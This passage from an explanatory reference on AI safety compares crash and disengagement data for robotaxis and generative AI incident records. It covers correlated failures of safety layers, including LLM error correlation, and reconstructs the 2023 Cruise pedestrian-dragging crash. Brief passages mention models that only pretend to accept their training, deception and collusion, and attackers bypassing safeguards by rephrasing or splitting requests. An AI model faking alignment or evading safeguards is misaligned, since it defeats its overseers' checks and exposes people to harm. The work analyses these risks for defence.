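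In *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) used software to group crashes by their sequence of events. They compared 555 crashes of automated Cruise and Waymo cars with 39,270 crashes of human-driven vehicles in cities in the western United States. The software measured the distance between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other, counting 1 for adding or removing an event and 2 for replacing one. For example, "car stops, other vehicle hits it" becomes "car turns right, stops, yields, other vehicle hits it" with two additions, so the distance is 2. Crashes separated by short distances went into the same group. The researchers interpreted the resulting 13 groups of automated crashes and 16 groups of human ones, and matched them by hand.

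In one report, a Waymo car preparing to turn right at a red light was yielding to cross traffic when another car hit its rear bumper at about 3 mph. This is typical of the automated right-turn crashes, 89% of which were rear-end collisions. In the matching human group, 61% were angle collisions, usually with a vehicle arriving from another direction. Andriola and colleagues infer that automated cars hesitate when the driver behind expects them to go. That is plausible, but the company's report contains no account of what the driver behind expected.

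Another group consists mainly of crashes in which the other vehicle ran a red light or a stop sign. In one crash in the group, a fire truck with its emergency lights on entered an intersection and collided with a Cruise car that had a green light. The researchers attribute the group to violations by the other vehicle, but they fault the Cruise car for not yielding to the fire truck. A developer who looked only at the group's name would miss a weakness in its own software.

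The two sets of crashes are also hard to compare. Intersections accounted for 68.5% of the automated crashes and 34.9% of the human ones, but robotaxis spend much of their time on busy city streets. People were injured in 36% of the human crashes and in either 11.6% or 14.5% of the automated ones (the study gives both figures). The human data come from police reports, which seldom include bumps at 3 mph. Including many harmless bumps in the automated set lowers its share of injuries even if both kinds of car injure people equally often. Andriola and colleagues acknowledge that the differences do not measure how safe automated cars are compared with human drivers.

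### When the system hands over or is switched off

Disengagements are far more numerous than crashes and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Companies testing in California filed 8,216 disengagement reports in 2022 and 6,562 in 2023. Khan and colleagues read the descriptions and created 38 labels in seven categories. Of the reports from both years whose cause was known, 24% fell under prediction, 21% under planning, 17% each under perception and system faults, 11% under control, 9% under localisation and 1% under factors outside the system.

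If the software misjudged where another car was going, the report falls under prediction, with the label "incorrect behavior/trajectory estimation of other road users". Prediction is the largest category, and every report in it has this label, so an engineer can't tell from the label whether the software has more trouble with cyclists or lorries. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels generally describe what the system did badly, not the root cause.

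The ranking also depends on who filed the reports. Planning led in 2022 with 30% but fell to 9% in 2023, when prediction led with 30%. Apple filed 73% of all reports in the first year and 49% in the second. Calculated from each company's percentages, Apple's share was about 82% of the planning reports in 2022 and 97% of the prediction reports in 2023. The change in ranking may mean that Apple's software got better at planning and worse at prediction, or that its staff started to describe the same events differently. Prediction also made up half of Zoox's reports in 2023, but Zoox filed only four that year.

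California gave the companies no fixed categories, and each decided for itself which disengagements to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over, and left out cases that would have been harmless. Drivers started about 86% of the reported disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution. A company with cautious drivers and a broad definition of a reportable disengagement would look worse than one with the same software but a narrow definition.

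Many reports also repeat the same wording. The 14,778 reports from the two years contained only 542 distinct descriptions, counting each year separately. When Khan and colleagues had a language model sort the 2023 reports, it agreed with their coding on about 95% of the reports but on only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. The 95% figure mostly reflects agreement on a few phrases that occur hundreds of times.

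### Incidents with generative AI

Records of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, look very different. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, collected 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people harmed, the harm and every contributing failure. They started with categories from earlier studies and revised them as they read, ending with 14 kinds of failure.

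Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. The researchers code these incidents as both "hallucination", because the system presented false information as fact, and "improper use", because the lawyers did not check it. Both failures were necessary for the harm. An investigator of a driverless taxi crash would seldom need the "improper use" code, because passengers do not check the software's decisions.

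Failures in how people used the system appeared in 301 of the 499 incidents. The largest group was malicious use, which crash categories leave out. It accounted for 198 incidents, many involving faked images, voices or videos of real people. Hallucination appeared in 56. Only nine of the 499 incidents involved physical harm.

The evidence behind each code is also weaker. Li and colleagues could not examine the systems' components, and they do not claim to have established causes. When reports did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong and that the owner suffered serious harm.

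News coverage also affects the numbers. A faked video of a politician makes a good story, but an employee who secretly lets a chatbot write a faulty report has good reason to keep quiet. Slow harm, such as artists gradually losing work, may never appear as a single event. Li and colleagues suspect that companies also under-report failures found in their own development and testing, because they have little reason to publish them. The 198 cases show that malicious use is a real and varied problem, but not that it causes 40% of the harm from generative AI.

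### What the federal crash reports leave out

Driving has a federal reporting rule, but its coverage is also uneven. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a level 2 feature was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. In April 2025, NHTSA narrowed the order with an amendment that took effect on 16 June. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the main changes.

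| Type of crash | Before the change | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is involved | Report within one day | Report within five days, if a vehicle strikes that person |
| An air bag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but the crash meets none of the conditions above | Report for both kinds of system | Report for automated driving systems only |
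| Any lesser crash of a car with an automated driving system | Report every one, monthly | Report monthly only if there is property damage and it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the striking |

The rule change in the last row affects the most common type of crash in the Californian studies. If a driver rolls into the back of a stopped robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report it to NHTSA. A fall in rear-end strikes between the 2024 and 2026 federal reports could therefore come entirely from the new rule, but an analyst might conclude that automated cars had stopped surprising the drivers behind them.

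NHTSA made the change because it wanted to concentrate on the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews. It also estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. In 2026 the agency requested a three-year extension of the modified order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the loss of the towing reports for driver assistance and calls for NHTSA to strengthen the programme instead. Those reports covered crashes that disabled a car but hurt nobody seriously, and such crashes might reveal a defect before it kills someone.

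The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA uses the reports to look for possible defects and decide which crashes to follow up, and a single alarming crash can be enough for that. Anyone who wants to know whether a type of crash is becoming more or less frequent needs the mileage too.

### Counting crashes without mileage

Suppose a robotaxi company drives 1 million miles in its first year and 4 million in its second, and all its crashes fall into two categories.

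| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 4 million |
| Crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind | 10 | 24 |
| Crashes while turning | 10 | 8 |
| Share of crashes from behind | 50% | 75% |
| Crashes from behind per million miles | 10 | 6 |
| Turning crashes per million miles | 10 | 2 |

Crashes from behind have become 40% less frequent per mile, even though both their number and their share of crashes have increased. Their share rose only because the rate of turning crashes fell even faster. Without the mileage data, crashes from behind would look like a growing problem.

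The same difficulty affects the trends that Andriola and colleagues report. In their data, the share of turning crashes fell over the years and the share of collisions with objects rose. They suggest that developers may have made the cars more assertive, so that the cars hesitate less when turning but hit more objects. But a fall in turning crashes would by itself increase the share of every other type of crash.

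When mileage data are missing, some researchers use the number of crashes of one type as a substitute. To study automatic emergency braking, for instance, they have assumed that the feature does not affect how often other vehicles hit a car from behind, so the number of these crashes roughly tracks how much the cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that this is unlikely to work for automated driving. The software controls the whole driving task, so it could affect every type of crash, including those in which the car surprises the driver behind and is hit.

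Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, want all developers to publish detailed mileage. They say only Waymo had done so by December 2025, with figures broken down by small map areas. Waymo has an interest in a standard it already meets, but the request is reasonable, and IIHS, which does not operate robotaxis, also wants standardised mileage reports.

A single fleet-wide total would not be enough, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that at first drove mainly in areas where crash rates were below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser areas, and the expected crash rate where it drove rose to more than 30% above the average. Even with unchanged software, its crashes per mile would probably have gone up.

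## Do the layers fail independently?

Safety engineers add layers because they expect each one to catch part of what the others miss. The benefit of another layer can be calculated, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. Leveson's main evidence against this assumption was Bhopal, where cost-cutting weakened several defences together. If the same thing happens in cars, the AI layers that Cummings wants to add will protect people much less than the same number of independent layers would.

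### The arithmetic of four layers

Suppose a robotaxi has four layers that protect pedestrians, and each misses 10% of hazards. If they fail independently, the second layer misses 10% of the hazards that got past the first, the third misses 10% of those that remain, and so on:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If four layers each miss one hazard in ten and fail independently, only one hazard in 10,000 gets through all four. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for ten such layers, which would let through one hazard in 10 billion. But if the ten layers always failed in the same cases, one hazard in ten would get through, just as with a single layer.

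Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a low sun defeats all four layers in 1% of cases. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several layers fail together. To keep its overall miss rate at 10%, each layer must miss slightly fewer hazards in the other 99% of cases: (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 1 in 11. If the layers fail independently in those cases, the share of hazards that gets through is

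0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)⁴ ≈ 0.01007

or about 1 in 99. That is 100 times as many as in the first calculation, yet a company that tested each layer separately would measure the same 10% miss rate. Testing the layers in pairs would not cause much alarm either. Two layers would miss the same hazard in 1.8% of cases instead of 1%, which is a correlation of only 0.09 on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together.

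The company might now consider a fifth layer.

| Layers | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five independent layers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four layers that a low sun can defeat | 1 in 99 |
| The same four, plus a fifth with the same weakness | 1 in 100 |
| The same four, plus an independent fifth that misses 10% | 1 in 993 |
| The same four, plus an independent fifth that misses 50% | 1 in 199 |

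A fifth layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection, because nearly all the hazards that still get through do so when the sun is low. Even if the fifth layer never failed in any other conditions, 1 in 100 hazards would still get through. A layer that misses half of all hazards is more useful, provided that low sun does not affect it.

### How AI gives layers a common cause

Sensors are the most obvious common cause of failure across layers. If the sun blinds a camera, perception, prediction and planning all work from the same bad image, and so does a remote assistant who sees the street through that camera. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted sensor or map does not defeat every layer.

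A monitor can also depend on the perception it is meant to check. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a safety function that checks each planned manoeuvre against rules about safe distances or traffic law. The planner and the safety function use the same model of the car's surroundings. If perception misses a pedestrian, the model omits her, and the safety function approves a path straight through her, however good its rules are. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, the software repeatedly lost Herzberg's track, which distorted its prediction of her path and every later decision that relied on that prediction.

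Training data is a less obvious common cause because it does not appear in a diagram of the car. A company could build a second perception network with a different design and train it on the same recordings. If those recordings contain few people pushing bicycles, both networks may fail to recognise one. Shared labels can have the same effect. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that companies often use another AI system to label the training data because there is too much for people to label. Every network trained on those labels can then learn the labelling system's mistakes.

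Tests often share a source with training, because engineers commonly divide one collection of recordings, train the network on most of it and test it on the rest. Such a test measures how well the network handles situations like those in the collection. If half-hidden pedestrians are rare in the collection, the network gets little practice with them and the test includes few examples that could reveal the weakness. If both parts contain the same labelling errors, the test counts the mistakes the network learns from them as correct answers.

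In TAIHA, an analyst could record this as a gap in design and a gap in testing, but the two entries would look like separate failures. An STPA control diagram would show some of these links, such as the planner and the safety function receiving the same feedback. It would not show that two networks were trained on the same recordings unless the analyst also included the development process, as Rismani and colleagues recommend.

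### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make layers fail independently by having separate teams build them. In N-version programming, each team writes its own version of a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system accepts the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

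In 1986, Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight published a test of this hope, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

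Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once in two cases.

The faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. For instance, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same habit from one teacher.

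Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. They had already warned in their original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and had said that N-version programming could still be worthwhile, although less reliable than it would be if failures were independent.

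Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 language models through five coding tools and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical fault. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

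Using different tools did little to prevent programs from failing on the same cases. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different tools, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still helped by removing unusual mistakes, but it had little effect on the one that several programs shared. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average and never more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them contained two programs with the same fault.

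### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The programs in these experiments came from a single specification, so they may have shared more faults than unrelated systems would. Measurements on language models cover many more tasks, because researchers can ask every model thousands of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies, so better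 models may make less varied errors.

Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because question writers make some of the wrong options tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes much of the agreement it found to such options. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%.

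A vote can also do worse than its best member because weaker models outvote it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, separated this effect from shared error. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

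Kohli converts the result into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of this kind could not raise the total above about 2.6. Some of the 51 items may have been ambiguous enough that the people disagreed too, but Kohli accounted for each item's difficulty, which explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on that task.

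People's errors are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The correlations between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

Average correlations can miss the worst cases, as the example of the low sun shows. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often every model fails at once. Chen also measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67 models.

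An obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the effect of shared error. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family, 0.26 against 0.36. But their rate of shared false acceptance was only slightly lower, 8.9% against 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was higher, 8.9% against 8.4%. The models' error rates mattered at least as much as their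 origins, so a company might do better with an accurate second model than with an unrelated but weaker one.

That advice suits layers that often fail. If two layers each miss 10% of hazards, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 3.7%. If each layer misses one hazard in 1,000, the same correlation raises that share about 300-fold, from one in a million to roughly one in 3,300. Dependence therefore matters most in systems that are supposed to be very safe, such as driverless cars.

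It is unclear how closely the results for language models apply to cars. A camera network and a lidar network receive different inputs, so they may share fewer errors than two chatbots that receive the same question. Two camera networks trained on one company's recordings may share more errors than the chatbots do.

### Layered defences for general-purpose AI

The Swiss cheese picture is also popular among people who work on the safety of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), where each slice is a line of research, such as making models robust or monitoring them.

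The International AI Safety Reports, which a large group of experts writes under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, apply the picture to safeguards. In an update of November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, name four layers:

- **Training:** for example, human feedback that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.
- **Deployment:** filters that block harmful requests or answers.
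- **Monitoring after deployment:** tools such as watermarks, which help people trace AI-generated material.
- **Societal resilience:** society's ability to resist harm, recover from it and adapt.

Bengio and colleagues also report that skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass the safeguards about half the time. Attackers make failures less independent because they search for a request that gets past every layer at once. A filter's average miss rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how it will perform against someone who has already found a way around the model's training.

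The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this approach as "layers of independent safeguards" and extends it beyond the AI model to measures such as controls on materials needed for a biological attack. It compares the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection although none is perfect. But these layers can fail together, since a person who distrusts medical advice may reject all three.

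The 2026 edition expects layers to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and perhaps less with systemic risks, such as those that arise when many AI systems interact with social institutions. It also warns that users can sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. It suggests, for example, combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It is doubtful that these four layers would fail independently if a company built them all from similar language models. Controls on laboratory materials are a better candidate for an independent layer, because someone who deceives a chatbot still has to obtain the chemicals.

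Dung and Mai examined the training layer more closely. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems act as people intend, and asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three can fail under the same five conditions. One is that the model only pretends to accept its training, and another is that judging an answer is as hard as producing it. If a company used all three techniques, any one of these five conditions could make them all fail together.

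Other combinations look better. Representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty, has only two of the seven weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has more, but the only clear weakness the two techniques share is that the model may behave well in training and badly in new situations.

These are judgements rather than measurements, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, and they are not always consistent. For example, their table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but they accept in the text that both might occur. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing in the same cases. The analysis is most useful as a list of combinations to test.

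### Different sensors, simple guards and direct measurement

Defenders of layering can accept this evidence and reply that engineers should design for independence instead of assuming it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car's safety function its own sensors, or at least its own perception software. The main system has to classify an object as a cyclist or a pedestrian to predict its path, but the safety function could keep a generous distance from every object without classifying it. In Tempe, such a function would not have needed to classify Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle.

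Separate perception has drawbacks. The two systems will sometimes disagree, and a car that brakes whenever either one detects an obstacle will brake unnecessarily more often. A car that merges their results needs a rule for doing so, and the rule can be faulty, as it was when the Cruise car rejected a correct lidar reading of a bus. Different sensors may also share a weakness. Dense fog, for instance, can impair both cameras and lidar.

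A second option is a simple guard that does not learn. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed area. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary, however badly the AI flies. A shuttle bus on its own closed track would also be easy to guard. On an ordinary street, the closest equivalent is conventional emergency braking, but many hazards do not come from straight ahead. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems had some success against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions.

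Nuclear power stations use a simple guard as the last of several layers. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. Engineers hold the shutdown system to the strictest standard, and the second layer mainly reduces how often they need it. This arrangement doesn't require the layers to fail independently, because together they can't miss more hazards than the best layer does alone. If the shutdown system misses at most one emergency in 10,000, so do the layers together, even if all the others fail at the same time. The same would be true of a car with a guard that good, but nobody yet knows how to build one for all the hazards of a city street.

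The third reply is to measure joint failures directly. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 and claim one in 100 million. They also say that no feasible test could establish independence at that level, although tests can justify modest confidence in independence or reveal signs of dependence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs.

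Some joint failures can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for shared mistakes, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look as if they are both correct.

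### What a vehicle fleet would have to record

Crash reports are a poor source for measuring whether the layers fail independently, because in a crash the layers have usually failed. An analyst also needs the far more common cases where at least one layer worked. A company could collect them by recording, for every hazard, what each layer detected and what it would have done alone. If the main software slows the car early for a pedestrian, the emergency brake never has to act, so engineers would have to replay the sensor data in a simulation to find out whether the emergency brake would have acted in time.

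The company would also need to know about hazards that every layer missed. A pedestrian whom the software never detected does not appear in its list of objects. People could look for such cases in a random sample of the raw video, or compare the software's list with recordings from roadside cameras. Without such checks, the worst joint failures would be missing from the data unless they ended in a crash.

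Suppose a fleet records 100,000 occasions on which a pedestrian crosses a car's path. The main software misses 100 of them, and the emergency brake, replayed on all 100,000, misses 1,000, or 1%. If the two fail independently, the brake should miss about one of the 100 pedestrians that the main software missed. Independent layers would share four or more misses only about 2% of the time. Twenty shared misses would be strong evidence of a common cause, and engineers could study those 20 recordings to find it. The company should also report the results separately for darkness, rain and half-hidden pedestrians, because two layers can look nearly independent on average and still fail together in one of these conditions.

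Such data could reveal strong dependence much sooner than it could establish independence. If two layers each missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and failed independently, we would expect about one joint failure in 100 million encounters. If they always failed together, we would expect about ten in the first 100,000.

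## One robotaxi crash classified by four methods

A company that measures how often its layers fail together must also decide what counts as a failure, and the method it chooses may affect the answer. Classifying one well-documented crash by several methods shows how much the answer can vary. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

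Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, using more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) redacted parts of Exponent's report and filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and drew the safety lessons that both had left out of scope.

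Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators for its report. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was also its client.

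### Two collisions in three seconds

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walking through the robotaxi's lane first. The software detected her and predicted that she would clear the lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent there. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action to protect someone in a crosswalk.

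Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the Nissan might hit her. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, without braking, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof until she fell into the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

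She landed 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which braking could have prevented that impact. The software sent its first braking command 0.53 seconds later, when the car had covered about two-thirds of the distance to her. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if the software had reacted to the first collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which leave 2.1 seconds between the first collision and the last useful moment to brake. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the robotaxi had several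 possible ways to avoid the impact.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software responded to a collision partly based on where the car had been hit. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over into the outermost lane. To locate the impact, the software used its record of the object's position just before contact. That record was unreliable because the software was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently by then. The lidar sensors that supported collision detection could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

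The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position as a valid stopping place. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

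Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, though, the car would apparently have stayed still if either error had not occurred. Exponent also found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the crash resembles the accidents Leveson describes in which no component fails.

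The software's error about the woman's position was enough to cause the dragging. Its failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian did not contribute, because after a collision the software treated any object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person.

### What the remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Notes from an internal review record that one of them saw the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and that "you could see and hear the bumps", and that another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not respond. Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, whereas Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation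 could not establish exactly what they saw.

A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did. About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a minor collision, based on information from the remote staff. It took about two hours to raise the rating to the highest level.

Other evidence was also slow to reach Cruise staff. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos but, as instructed, brought the phone to Cruise's premises instead of posting them to the usual channel. He believed the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy. A full video from the car was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff until 6:28 a.m., when all the car's other data had finished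 uploading. By then an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. It was called the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. Connection problems interfered with the video in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The video played properly only in an afternoon meeting with the city's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials asked about the dragging. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team was telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

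NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports left out the dragging. A paralegal had drafted them with little oversight. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA until early November.

Three penalties followed:

- **California Public Utilities Commission:** $112,500, the maximum, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reports.
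- **NHTSA:** $1.5 million in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and the miles driven in each postal area.
- **Federal prosecutors:** a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under a three-year agreement that suspends prosecution if Cruise keeps its terms.

All three concerned what Cruise told officials, whereas the recall concerned how its cars drove. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to correct how they behaved after a collision, and stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision.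 NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's business.

### The same facts under four methods

The table's first column contains published facts. **The classifications in the other four columns are original to this reference and apply each method's definitions.** "Split" means that more than one category fits and there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. The failure causes in the last column are descriptions, not the taxonomy's official labels. The bottom row gives the main remedy that follows from each analysis and notes where somebody has published a similar one.

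| Published fact | HFACS | TAIHA | STPA | Goals, Methods and Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian and fled | Captured: unsafe act; fleeing was a violation | Missed by the AI layers | Captured only as a circumstance | Missed |
| The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit her | Missed | Split: design or testing | Captured: braking too late | Captured: planning failure |
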